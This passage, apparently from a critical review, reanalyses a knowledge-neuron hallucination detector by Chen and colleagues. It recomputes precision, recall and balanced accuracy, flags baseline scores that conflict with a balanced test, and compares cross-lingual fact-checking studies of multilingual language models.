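The Golden condition is still useful as an experiment because it indicates how much pooling worsens the detector's performance. Chen and colleagues infer that more precise localization improves fact-checking, and F1 was higher in the Golden condition in all four comparisons. For LLaMA2's degenerate neurons, it was 0.682, compared with 0.502 for pooled ones. Most of that gain came from accepting more true statements, since precision rose only from 0.505 to 0.530. Even neurons chosen with full knowledge of the right answer were therefore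 often active enough for the detector to accept a wrong one.

### Facts inside longer texts

In a supplementary test, Chen and colleagues rewrote simple queries as longer, more complex passages. They prompted LLaMA2 to reduce each passage to a short sentence with a subject, a predicate and an object, then applied the detector. GPT-2 only repeated the prompt, so they left it out of the results.

| Choice of neurons | Method | P | R | F1 |
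|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Knowledge neurons | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Relation | Degenerate neurons | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Golden | Knowledge neurons | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Golden | Degenerate neurons | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| None | Direct question | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

F1 was higher for the complex passages than for simple statements with pooled degenerate neurons (0.56 compared with 0.502), but lower with Golden neurons (0.62 compared with 0.682). Chen and colleagues suggest that processing a complex text makes the model more sensitive to specific facts, which helps when the neurons are located imprecisely. They did not test this, and there are other possible explanations. When a model rewrites a passage, it may correct a false answer, introduce a new error or fail to produce a usable sentence. Any of these would change which statements the detector judged.

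The prompt makes such changes likely, because at least two of its nine examples of how to simplify a passage add a name that the passage does not contain. In the first example, the passage has a placeholder for the name of an athlete who plays for an unnamed team. The simplified version names the athlete as Valentino Rossi and uses the placeholder for the team instead. In another, the simplified sentence mentions France, although the passage does not. A model that followed these examples would add names to a text instead of extracting them. The test shows that the detector can run on the output of a rewriting step, but not that this step preserved the facts.

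### Why shared neurons might not separate Dodoma from Dar es Salaam

Neurons that recur for Ireland, Peru and other countries may respond to capitals in general, so it is unclear why they would be more active for the right capital of Tanzania than for a wrong one.

The problem is easier to see if one divides the average activation A for a subject s and an object o into four parts:

A(s, o) = R + S(s) + O(o) + M(s, o)

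R is the activity due to the relation, S(s) the part due to the subject, O(o) the part due to the object, and M(s, o) whatever depends on the combination of the two. Both statements about Tanzania have the same R and the same S, so the difference between them is:

O(Dodoma) − O(Dar es Salaam) + M(Tanzania, Dodoma) − M(Tanzania, Dar es Salaam)

Only M can reflect whether the city is the right one for the country. But keeping neurons because they recur within a relation favours a large R, which does not help separate true statements from false ones.

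*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for such neurons. The researchers compared neuron activity on prompts about one relation with activity on prompts about others, in two sizes of Llama-2. They ranked neurons by how well each one's activity alone separated the two groups of prompts, and took the top 3,000 for each of 12 relations. Each set was 0.4% of the 835,584 feed-forward units they counted in the smaller model. They then switched off each set and tested the model on 50 other facts about that relation, which shared no subjects with the facts used to find the neurons. Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

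Liu and colleagues found the neurons using prompts of the form "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", which contain no object. The neurons therefore respond to the relation before any answer appears. They help the model produce a right answer, but their activity at that point cannot indicate whether someone else's answer is right. Liu and colleagues selected neurons by activity rather than attribution, so they may not have found the neurons that AMIG would. Their results still show that neurons can be important to a whole relation without distinguishing between its facts.

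Some recurring neurons may not be specific to one relation. In his test of GPT-2 Small's last layer, Balogh found that an average of 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt belonged to the same group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Such neurons would pass a frequency threshold for capitals, employers and sports teams. Balogh's test was small, but neither detection experiment checked for such neurons, for example by judging statements about capitals with neurons pooled from another relation. Neither compared its chosen neurons with random ones.

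M could still differ between true and false statements if the shared neurons respond to how expected a word is. Balogh describes seven neurons whose joint activity marks predictable text, and three of them are among the eight that recurred for most of his factual prompts. Neurons like these could react to "Lima" after "The capital of Tanzania is" because the word is unexpected there. The detector would then measure the sentence's probability indirectly, and familiar falsehoods and rare names would cause errors, as they do when probability is measured directly.

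The detector could also succeed through O, without any information about the subject. In LAMA's continent relation, for example, 72% of the right answers are "Antarctica". If a test has one true and one false statement for each place, 72% of the true statements name Antarctica. At most 28% of the false statements do, because those about places in Antarctica must name another continent. A neuron that responds only to the word "Antarctica" would therefore classify at least 72% of each group correctly, for an F1 of at least 0.72, which is higher than any F1 in either experiment. Few relations are this unbalanced, but the effect exists wherever some answers are much more common than others.

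The subject causes a different problem, because the detector uses one threshold for all subjects. In the example, the neurons' activation averages 1.6 for the true statement about Tanzania and 1.1 for the false one. If the neurons were 0.8 more active for any statement about France, a false statement about its capital would average 1.9, which is above the threshold of 1.3, and the detector would accept it as true.

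A balanced test could isolate M. It would use two true statements, such as those that pair Tanzania with Dodoma and Peru with Lima, and two false ones that swap the capitals. Every country and every city then appears once in a true statement and once in a false one. Subtracting the total for the false statements from the total for the true ones cancels R, S and O:

M(Tanzania, Dodoma) + M(Peru, Lima) − M(Tanzania, Lima) − M(Peru, Dodoma)

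If this difference were usually positive, the neurons would be responding to the combination of country and city. They might still be responding to how often the two names appear together rather than to which city is the capital, so the test would also need false statements such as "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam." Chen and colleagues swapped objects at random and report only overall scores, so their results do not separate these effects.

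### What became of the detector

Chen and colleagues left out both the test on simple statements and the test on complex texts when they published *Cracking Factual Knowledge* at the ACL conference in 2025, and they give no reason. The final paper presents two other uses for degenerate neurons: helping models learn new facts and making them robust to damaged queries.

Chen and colleagues also made the learning experiment harder than in the preprint by having the models learn from passages of ordinary prose containing invented answers. When only the degenerate neurons could change, LLaMA2's accuracy on new facts was 68%, compared with 98% in the preprint. The later version omits the detection tests. This does not mean that they failed, since authors also cut experiments to save space or narrow a paper's focus. In the limitations section, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that recent work increasingly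 challenges the theory of knowledge neurons, but they maintain that the theory holds under many conditions.

No one seems to have independently replicated the detector, and its only known reuse is in Chen and colleagues' second experiment. The most similar work is *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, which uses the same kind of average to measure recall and, as in the Golden condition, uses the known answer to locate the neurons.

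Later detectors that use individual neurons choose them differently. Gao and colleagues trained a classifier on a model's right and wrong answers and kept the neurons that the classifier gave weight to. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) ranks neurons from all layers by its own score and trains a classifier on those it selects. This classifier uses the neurons' activity at the last token of the question, so it predicts the model's own errors instead of checking statements.

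## How large the gains over the baselines are

The largest gain that Chen and colleagues report is 167,150%, for m-GPT in Chinese. F1 was 0.0004 when the model classified statements directly and 0.669 with the detector, which is 1,672.5 times as high.

The baseline is so close to zero that rounding alone could put the gain anywhere from about 149,000% to 191,000%, since the printed 0.0004 could be any value from 0.00035 to 0.00045. Comparing the detector with other baselines and working out how many false statements it accepted would be a better way to judge it, but Chen and colleagues do neither. The figures marked as calculated below are new calculations from their published precision, recall and F1.

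### Comparison with always answering "true"

On a test with equal numbers of true and false statements, a rule that labels everything true has an F1 of 0.667. The table compares the detector with this rule.

| Language | Model | Detector's F1 | Published gain over the direct method | Difference from always "true" (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | m-BERT | 0.541 | +49% | −19% |
| English | m-GPT | 0.433 | +1,962% | −35% |
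| Chinese | m-BERT | 0.654 | +3,170% | −2% |
| Chinese | m-GPT | 0.669 | +167,150% | +0.35% |
| English | BERT | 0.535 | +16% | −20% |
| English | GPT-2 | 0.415 | +1,876% | −38% |

Five of the six F1 scores are lower than that of a rule that accepts every statement, and the gain of 167,150% shrinks to 0.35% against that rule. But this comparison understates the detector's usefulness in Chinese. With m-BERT, 87% of the Chinese statements it accepted were true, which makes it far more useful than the rule despite its slightly lower F1.

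### False positive rates on a balanced test

Precision and recall are enough to calculate the false positive rate if the test is balanced. Suppose it has n true and n false statements, and the detector has recall R and precision P. It accepts R × n true statements. These make up a share P of everything it accepts, so it accepts R × n / P statements in total. Subtracting the true ones leaves R × n × (1 − P) / P false ones, and dividing by n gives:

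false positive rate = R × (1 − P) / P

For m-BERT in English, the detector would accept 59.9% of the true statements and 61.6% of the false ones (0.599 × 0.507 / 0.493 = 0.616), for a balanced accuracy of (0.599 + 0.384) / 2 = 0.49.

| Language | Model | Recall | False positive rate (calculated) | Balanced accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | m-BERT | 0.599 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| English | m-GPT | 0.709 | 1.57 | impossible |
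| Chinese | m-BERT | 0.524 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Chinese | m-GPT | 0.511 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| English | BERT | 0.571 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| English | GPT-2 | 0.608 | 1.32 | impossible |

If the tests were balanced, the detector worked fairly well in Chinese and no better than guessing with the two BERT models in English.

The English results for m-GPT and GPT-2 cannot come from a balanced test, because that would require a false positive rate above 1. With 100 true and 100 false statements, m-GPT's recall means that the detector accepted about 71 true ones. For a precision of 0.311, it would have had to accept about 228 statements in total. About 157 of those would be false, which is more than the 100 false statements in the test.

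On a balanced test, precision is always at least half of recall. The recall for m-GPT is 0.709, so its precision should be at least 0.355, but the published precision is 0.311. Averaging the scores over relations does not explain this discrepancy, because the same limit applies to the averages. It also applies if Chen and colleagues counted false statements as the positive class.

### What the direct method's scores imply

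The baseline scores are even harder to reconcile with a balanced test. A method with a recall of 1 cannot have a precision below the prevalence of true statements, because at worst it also accepts every false statement, which makes its precision equal to that prevalence.

For m-GPT in Chinese, the direct method had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.0002, so there must have been at least 4,999 false statements for every true one. When recall is below 1, the minimum ratio of false to true statements can be calculated from the formula for the false positive rate.

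| Language | Model | Direct precision | Direct recall | Minimum number of false statements per true one (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | m-BERT | 0.222 | 0.986 | 3.5 |
| English | m-GPT | 0.010 | 1.000 | 99 |
| Chinese | m-BERT | 0.010 | 1.000 | 99 |
| Chinese | m-GPT | 0.0002 | 1.000 | 4,999 |
| English | BERT | 0.301 | 0.983 | 2.3 |
| English | GPT-2 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 99 |

These numbers conflict with the design Chen and colleagues describe, in which each fact gets one randomly chosen wrong object. Rounding makes little difference. Even if the precision of 0.0002 was rounded down from 0.00025, the minimum for m-GPT in Chinese is still 3,999.

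Such a test would also have needed about 180,000 false statements, more than five times the 34,039 facts in T-REx, the larger of mLAMA's two sources. The detector's recall for m-GPT in Chinese was 0.511, which requires at least 45 true statements, and the test would have 3,999 false statements for each true one.

### Possible explanations

Chen and colleagues may have paired each fact with many wrong objects and described only one as an example. Always answering "true" would then have an F1 close to zero, and the detector would be much better than the balanced calculation suggests. The next table shows the detector's balanced accuracy in English for different numbers of false statements per true one.

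| Model | Neurons, 1 false | Neurons, 2 false | Neurons, 99 false | Direct, 99 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m-BERT | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| m-GPT | impossible | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| BERT | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 | impossible | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With 99 false statements per true one, the detector does well for all four models, but the direct method is nearly perfect for m-BERT and BERT. m-BERT, asked directly, would have accepted 98.6% of the true statements and only 3.5% of the false ones. These rates would contradict Chen and colleagues' conclusions that the neurons improve detection in every setting and that models asked directly tend to call statements true.

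The four models may have been tested on different sets of statements. For m-BERT, the neurons outperform the direct method when the test has between 3.5 and about 7.3 false statements per true one, and do worse above that. For BERT, the range is 2.3 to about 4.2. The published gains could be real for all four models only if the tests for the BERT models had far fewer false statements per true one than those for the GPT models.

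The direct method and the detector may also have judged different statements. For example, the direct method may have treated every candidate word for the blank as a separate statement, giving many false statements per fact, while the detector judged about one true and one false statement per fact. The two F1 scores would then come from tests with different proportions of false statements, and the percentage gains would be meaningless. A mistake in calculating the baseline is also possible.

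Neither the paper nor the README in heng840's repository states how balanced the test is or what the direct method computes. The first place to look for these details is the repository's script *hallucination_detection.py*.

Much of a detector's apparent success can come from the make-up of the test. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) re-examined ReDeEP, which detects hallucinations in answers that a model writes from supplied documents. ReDeEP's original evaluation combined three kinds of task, and its scores were generally lower when the tasks were separated. The paper attributes the high combined score to a spurious correlation. On one of the tasks, with LLaMA-2 7B, ReDeEP had an F1 of 0.77 but an AUROC of 0.395, which is worse than guessing.

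Combining tasks can raise a detector's score. Suppose a model hallucinates in 80 of 100 answers on one task and in 40 of 100 on another. A detector that recognises only the task, and gives every answer in the first task the same high score and every answer in the second the same low score, has an AUROC of 0.5 on each task but 0.71 on both together. The same could happen across relations in Chen and colleagues' test if some relations had a larger share of true statements than others. A breakdown by relation would show this.

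### The second experiment

The scores that Chen and colleagues published in 2024 for GPT-2 and LLaMA2 are all possible on a balanced test. The pooled neurons' precision is also close to 0.5, as one would expect from guessing on such a test. Assuming that it was balanced, the same formula gives these results:

| Choice of neurons | Method | GPT-2 F1 | GPT-2 balanced accuracy (calculated) | LLaMA2 F1 | LLaMA2 balanced accuracy (calculated) |
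|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Knowledge neurons | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.468 | 0.482 |
| Relation | Degenerate neurons | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.502 | 0.505 |
| Golden | Knowledge neurons | 0.618 | 0.606 | 0.643 | 0.589 |
| Golden | Degenerate neurons | 0.667 | 0.576 | 0.682 | 0.554 |
| None | Direct question | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.022 |

Pooled degenerate neurons performed at chance in both models, and pooled ordinary knowledge neurons did slightly worse.

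In the Golden condition, where the search for neurons uses the right answer, both kinds of neuron did better than chance. Ordinary knowledge neurons had the higher balanced accuracy in both models, but degenerate neurons had the higher F1 because they led the detector to accept more statements, both true and false. In LLaMA2, the detector accepted 95.5% of the true statements and 84.7% of the false ones with degenerate neurons, compared with 74.1% and 56.4% with ordinary knowledge neurons. GPT-2's best F1 was 0.667, the same as a rule that always answers "true" would get.

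This does not prove that ordinary knowledge neurons carry more information, because the two detectors accepted very different shares of the statements and a different threshold might have changed either result. AUROC would allow a fairer comparison, but Chen and colleagues do not report it.

For the test on longer, rewritten passages, Chen and colleagues report scores only for LLaMA2, and only to two decimal places. These scores give approximate results:

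| Choice of neurons | Method | F1 | Balanced accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Knowledge neurons | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Relation | Degenerate neurons | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Golden | Knowledge neurons | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Golden | Degenerate neurons | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The ranking again depends on the measure, with degenerate neurons scoring higher on F1 in both conditions and ordinary knowledge neurons scoring higher on balanced accuracy. Using the right answer to find degenerate neurons no longer improved balanced accuracy, which was about the same in the Golden condition as with pooled neurons.

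The direct method's scores are again suspicious. On a balanced test, GPT-2 would have correctly judged only 1.5% of the true statements and 1.5% of the false ones. Random guessing would be right about half the time. To be wrong this consistently, GPT-2 would have to distinguish true statements from false ones, and reversing its answers would give a balanced accuracy of 0.985. More likely, many replies were neither "True" nor "False", and the scoring counted them as errors. GPT-2 isn't trained to follow instructions, so it may simply have continued the text. The baseline would then measure how well the model follows the answer format, and beating it would be weak evidence that the neurons help detect false statements.

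### Missing controls

Neither experiment tested random neurons. If an equal number of random neurons separated true from false statements just as well, the search for knowledge neurons would add nothing. Chen and colleagues did include random neurons in other experiments. LLaMA2 reached 68% accuracy on new facts when only the degenerate neurons could change during training, but it still reached 48% with the same number of random neurons, so the choice of neurons accounted for only part of the 68%.

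The experiments also lack a comparison with the model's own probabilities. Each false statement came from a true one, so the researchers had both objects and could have checked, without searching for neurons, whether the model gave "Dodoma" a higher probability than "Dar es Salaam". In the LAMA tests by Petroni and colleagues, the larger version of BERT ranked the right word first, and so above any false alternative, for 32.3% of the T-REx facts. If it chose at random for the remaining 67.7%, it would still be right for about 66% of all pairs (32.3% + 33.9%).

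The detector's balanced accuracy for BERT was 0.50 on a balanced test. The comparison is rough because the facts and possibly the version of BERT differ, and because choosing between two statements is easier than judging one alone. A fairer baseline would also judge each statement alone, accepting it if its object's probability is above a threshold.

The direct method also had no tuned threshold, while the detector had one, λ. A model that accepts nearly every statement may still give true ones a higher probability of being "True", so accepting only statements above a suitable cut-off could turn a baseline that looks useless into a reasonable one. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to choose both thresholds on statements outside the test set.

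Neither experiment has confidence intervals, and readers can't calculate them from the published scores because the number of test statements isn't given. With 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, a balanced accuracy near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.02. Distinguishing LLaMA2's 0.505 from chance would take nearly 20,000 statements of each kind. TempLAMA has only about 35,000 entries, and Chen and colleagues used some of them to find the neurons. The Chinese results are far enough above chance that even 100 statements of each kind would rule out guessing, provided the test was balanced.

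## Results in English, Chinese and other languages

Chen and colleagues tested their detector in English and Chinese. For each language, they used queries in that language to locate neurons, then used those neurons to judge statements in the same language. No published experiment has used neurons found with queries in one of these languages to check statements in the other, so the results do not show whether the same neurons respond to a fact in both.

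### Possible reasons for the higher Chinese scores

The detector scored higher in Chinese than in English with both multilingual models, and Chen and colleagues do not explain why.

The published scores show that the percentage gains in Chinese are huge because the baselines are near zero. But the detector's precision, which does not depend on the baselines, was also much higher in Chinese than in English, at 0.87 versus 0.49 for m-BERT and 0.97 versus 0.31 for m-GPT.

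A different mix of true and false statements could affect precision. The baseline scores imply more false statements per true one in Chinese than in English, which would make the Chinese result more impressive. A balanced Chinese test is only conjecture, but suppose m-BERT's detector had one and accepted 52% of the true statements and 8% of the false ones. With seven false statements for every true one, its precision would fall to 0.49, the same as in English.

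The English and Chinese tests may also have used different facts. Kassner and colleagues warn that absolute scores on mLAMA are not comparable between languages, because each language has its own subset of the triples, so they compare each language with English on the same facts. Chen and colleagues do not mention doing this. If well-known people and places are more likely to have a Chinese name in the database, the Chinese test would contain easier facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) supports part of this argument, since it found that, within each language, models were better at recalling facts that appeared more often in their training text. Nobody has shown that mLAMA's Chinese subset favours such facts.

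Translation errors are a less likely cause. Native speakers checked mLAMA's German, Hindi and Japanese templates, but not the Chinese ones. They corrected 6 templates in German and 14 each in Hindi and Japanese, which raised m-BERT's share of correct answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Kassner and colleagues also compared their machine-translated templates with human translations in 14 languages and found a difference of only one point. Errors in the Chinese templates would also be more likely to lower the scores than raise them.

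Another possible explanation is the way models split words into tokens. m-BERT splits Chinese text into single characters, so the Chinese name for Dodoma, 多多马, becomes three tokens. AMIG needs the probability of the correct answer, but Chen and colleagues do not state how they calculate it for an answer of several tokens. If they used only the first character, the search would find neurons that favour a character shared by many names. It is unclear whether this would help or hurt the detector. The available evidence gives no reason to expect an advantage for Chinese. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri et al., 2026) found that models answered questions about capitals less accurately in languages that their tokenizers split into more pieces, but it did not test Chinese.

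The thresholds may also be a cause, since AMIG uses a separate factor for each language. A stricter factor in Chinese would leave fewer neurons, and these might be more specific to the facts. Chen and colleagues may also have set the detector's own thresholds separately for each language. They report none of these values, so this is conjecture. A stricter factor in Chinese would fit with the suppression and amplification tests, in which AMIG's neurons also scored higher in Chinese than in English.

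Feed-forward layers may matter more in some languages than in others. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, studied where the answer first emerges in XGLM and EuroLLM, two multilingual models that process text from left to right. In English the answer emerged mainly from attention, while in most other languages feed-forward layers often produced it without attention producing it first. A method that examines only feed-forward neurons could therefore work better outside English, but the study did not include Chinese, and nobody has tested whether this difference affects detection.

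### Identical claims in both languages

Newer models judge the same claims better in English than in other languages. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,500 claims, each in eight languages. Half were false, and the false claims had the wrong object, as in Chen and colleagues' test. Ahmad and colleagues scored each claim by how much the model preferred the answer "true" to "false". The table shows the AUROC of these scores.

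| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.772 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.659 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.762 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.824 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.790 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.862 |
| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.820 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.855 |

All eight models did better in English, including Qwen and DeepSeek, which come from Chinese companies. Fact recall shows a similar difference. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), a model that answered directly in the language of the question recalled 44.5% of the facts in English and 36.7% in Chinese.

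These studies used the models' own answers instead of knowledge neurons, so they do not directly contradict Chen and colleagues' scores. But they make it unlikely that false statements are simply easier to recognise in Chinese. The scores more plausibly reflect the facts, thresholds or other details of Chen and colleagues' test.

### Language-independent knowledge neurons

Chen and colleagues call a neuron language-independent if their search finds it for the same fact in every language. If N₁ is the set of knowledge neurons for a fact in the first language, N₂ the set in the second, and so on up to K languages, the language-independent neurons are the intersection:

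L = N₁ ∩ N₂ ∩ … ∩ N_K

For example, if the search finds neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the English query about Tanzania's capital and neurons 2, 4 and 7 with the Chinese one, neurons 2 and 4 are language-independent. If a Swahili query returned neurons 4, 8 and 9, only neuron 4 would remain. Adding a language can never enlarge the set. Chen and colleagues report results only for English and Chinese, so "language-independent" here means shared by these two languages.

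In both m-BERT and m-GPT, most of these neurons were in the last one or two layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that language-independent facts are high-level features, which a model can encode only in its late layers.

Chance would produce almost no overlap. Two random sets of 20 neurons from m-BERT's 36,864 would share an average of 20 × 20 / 36,864, or about 0.01 neurons. But the shared neurons need not be specific to the fact. Balogh found neurons in GPT-2 Small that scored highly for most prompts. Similar neurons in m-BERT would appear in both the English and Chinese sets for most facts, and so would seem language-independent. Intersecting the English neurons for Tanzania's capital with the Chinese neurons for an unrelated fact would test this. If that overlap were as large as the overlap for the same fact, the shared neurons would have little to do with Tanzania. Chen and colleagues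 do not report such a comparison.

### The cross-lingual editing test

Chen and colleagues tested whether these neurons matter in both languages by suppressing or amplifying them and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. They used the same score as in their localization test, where neurons that affect all facts equally would score 2.

Chen and colleagues compared editing the neurons shared by both languages, the neurons found in the other language, and the neurons of both languages, one language after the other. The first column of the table appears to give the language in which they measured the effect. The last column gives the earlier AMIG scores, for which they edited all the neurons found in the same language.

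| Language | Model | Shared neurons | Other language's neurons | Both languages in turn | Same language's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | m-BERT | 2.359 | 2.139 | 3.800 | 4.035 |
| English | m-GPT | 2.542 | 2.400 | 4.285 | 5.603 |
| Chinese | m-BERT | 7.175 | 2.292 | 4.092 | 10.285 |
| Chinese | m-GPT | 8.868 | 2.350 | 3.654 | 7.859 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that language-independent neurons make cross-lingual editing easier. In Chinese, these neurons scored more than three times as high as the neurons found in English, but in English they scored only 10% higher than the neurons found in Chinese with m-BERT and 6% higher with m-GPT.

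They also conclude that editing the languages one after another may give worse results, possibly because several edits interfere with one another. They support this with the Chinese scores, which were 43% and 59% lower than those for the shared neurons. In their summary, they leave out the English scores, which were 61% and 69% higher. Interference between edits cannot explain why the same procedure helped in one language and hurt in the other.

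The English scores count against the idea that the shared neurons store the fact independently of language. The scores of 2.359 and 2.542 are close to the neutral value of 2, so editing these neurons had little effect specific to the target fact. Editing all the English neurons gave scores about twice as high, so most of the specific effect in English must have depended on neurons not shared with Chinese.

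The scores for the other language's neurons are also close to 2 in all four cases, which suggests that neurons found in one language have little specific effect in the other. This is surprising for Chinese, because the English set contains all the shared neurons, which had a strong effect in Chinese on their own. The additional English neurons may have disturbed unrelated Chinese facts or partly cancelled the effect on the target fact. Chen and colleagues do not report the changes behind each ratio, so it is impossible to tell which happened.

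The test also does not show that a fact can be replaced in all languages at once. Chen and colleagues give the example of changing the stored capital of Tanzania from Dar es Salaam to Dodoma in every language, but in the experiment they only raised or lowered the probability of the existing answer. They also did not use the shared neurons in their detector, although doing so would have been a natural way to test whether a signal of truth carries over between languages.

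### Whether models share facts across languages

Some evidence suggests that multilingual models do not store facts in a single form. Kassner and colleagues asked m-BERT the same questions in many languages. Taking the most common answer raised its score from 35.0% in English alone to 41.1%, above the English-only BERT's 38.5%. If m-BERT had drawn on the same stored facts in every language, pooling its answers would have made little difference.

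In *Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models*, Guerin, Nefdt and Chemla (2025) applied Dai and colleagues' method to BERT, OPT, Llama and Gemma models in ten languages. They found knowledge neurons that recurred across several languages, in some cases all ten, and concluded that these models have a partly unified system for retrieving facts.

Guerin and colleagues also separate three things a model needs to complete "The capital of France is ___": the concepts involved (France and Paris), the relation between them, and the structure of the query, including its language. Some of the neurons they found encode concepts such as entities, while others have a less clear role and respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that encodes only an entity is of little use for detecting false statements about it, even if all ten languages share that neuron.

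Fierro and colleagues traced the process in more detail by moving activity from one query to another. They ran an English query, took the vector at its last position in one layer, and inserted it at the same place while the model processed a query in another language. They then observed which answer came out. Two of their examples show what the vector contains:

| English query | Query that receives the vector | Frequent type of answer | What the vector contained |
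|---|---|---|---|
| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | "París", in Spanish | The relation, but not yet the language |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is) | "Berlin", in English | The relation and the language, but not yet the answer |

In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation reached the last position first, followed by the output language, and the model extracted the answer only after both had arrived. In mT5, which has separate parts for reading and writing text, the relation and the language arrived at about the same time. Fierro and colleagues conclude that models represent subjects and relations largely independently of language, but extract the answer in a language-specific way.

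The experiment covered English and ten other languages, but included only facts that the models recalled correctly. EuroLLM got 2,332 facts right in English, 308 in Korean and 42 in Japanese. The results therefore describe only how models recall facts correctly in a given language, and cannot explain why they fail to recall so many others.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' explanation for the location of their language-independent neurons. If the output language enters before the answer does, the last layers should be the most language-specific. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) also describes neurons that shift activity from a shared space of meanings towards the space of one output language, and finds they are specific to that language. The models differ, so m-BERT and m-GPT might work differently. But the shared neurons in their last layers could also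 be general-purpose neurons that affect the output in any language.

### Using a detector trained in one language on another

No one has tried this with knowledge neurons, but several studies have with trained detectors. Most of these detectors predict whether a model's own answer will be wrong, instead of checking a given statement.

Datta and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activity of four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, while the models answered questions about capitals. The table gives the average AUROC for classifiers that use attention activity. The values for English training are calculated from the drops they report for each model.

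| Test language | Trained on the same language | Trained on English only | Trained on all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

In Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, the detectors trained on English performed close to chance. Training on a mixture that included the test language almost completely restored their performance. The models' activity in these languages therefore contained a useful signal that the English-trained detectors did not detect.

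How well a detector transfers also depends heavily on the model. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on six models' answers to the English original and an Arabic translation of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the detectors' AUROC on the Arabic questions.

| Model | Trained on Arabic | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|
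| Phi-4-mini | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.760 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.706 | 0.667 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.794 | 0.634 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.647 | 0.507 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.789 | 0.433 |

With Phi-4-mini, training the detector on English worked as well as training it on Arabic. Detectors for the two models built mainly for Arabic transferred worst, and SILMA's did worse than guessing. Alansari and colleagues attribute this to weaker alignment between the two languages in models optimised for Arabic. A good result in one direction does not guarantee one in the other. With Aya, a detector trained on Arabic scored only 0.573 on English questions, while one trained on English scored 0.829.

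Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) obtained some of the best transfer results in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*. They trained probes to distinguish questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", from corrected versions that name OpenAI. This task is closer to checking statements, because the error is already in the text the model reads. The test covered eight languages, including English and Chinese. In the layer of Qwen2.5-7B where probes transferred best, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate in English and 79% accurate in Khmer, the language to which probes transferred worst.

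Xiao and colleagues then used translated pairs of questions to calculate a linear map from the activity in one language to the activity in another. This nearly closed the gap between languages without retraining the probes. With Qwen2.5-14B, a probe trained on Chinese gave the best result for Thai, 88.3%, ahead of the probes trained on Thai.

Transfer was weakest in the early layers, strongest in the middle or upper-middle layers, and weaker again in the last layers. Datta and colleagues used activity from the final layer, which may partly explain why their detectors transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues' language-independent neurons are also mostly in the last layers, so they may be a poor choice for a multilingual detector.

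Xiao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bürger and colleagues in which probes trained on true and false statements in English worked to some extent in German. Ahmad and colleagues provide more detailed evidence, although they did not test a probe trained in one language on another. Llama-3B's own verdicts on Arabic claims had an AUROC of 0.523, but a probe trained on its activity for Arabic claims reached 0.871. Across the eight models, such probes averaged 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other languages.

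Ahmad and colleagues then shifted and rotated the models' activity for each language to match their activity for the same claims in English. This raised Llama-3B's AUROC in Arabic to 0.841. In Chinese, the average over the eight models rose only from 0.793 to 0.819, and DeepSeek-67B's AUROC in Arabic rose only from 0.642 to 0.658. When the researchers paired the claims at random before calculating the correction, performance fell well below that of the unmodified models, so the improvement depended on matching each claim with its translation.

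The same differences between languages would affect Chen and colleagues' detector. Suppose its English neurons average 1.6 for a true statement and 1.1 for a false one, and the detector accepts statements that average above 1.3. If all their activations were 0.6 lower in Chinese, the averages would be 1.0 and 0.5, and the detector would reject both statements. Subtracting each language's average activation would fix this without requiring anyone to know which statements are true.

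Shifting the averages is not enough if different neurons carry the signal in each language. Xiao and colleagues found that correcting only the averages left a gap, and Ahmad and colleagues got 43% of their improvement from the shift alone, compared with 74% from the rotation alone. A rotation changes how the signal is spread over the model's activity. A detector that averages a fixed set of neurons cannot adjust to that, so it would need a new set for each language, as in Chen and colleagues' original tests.

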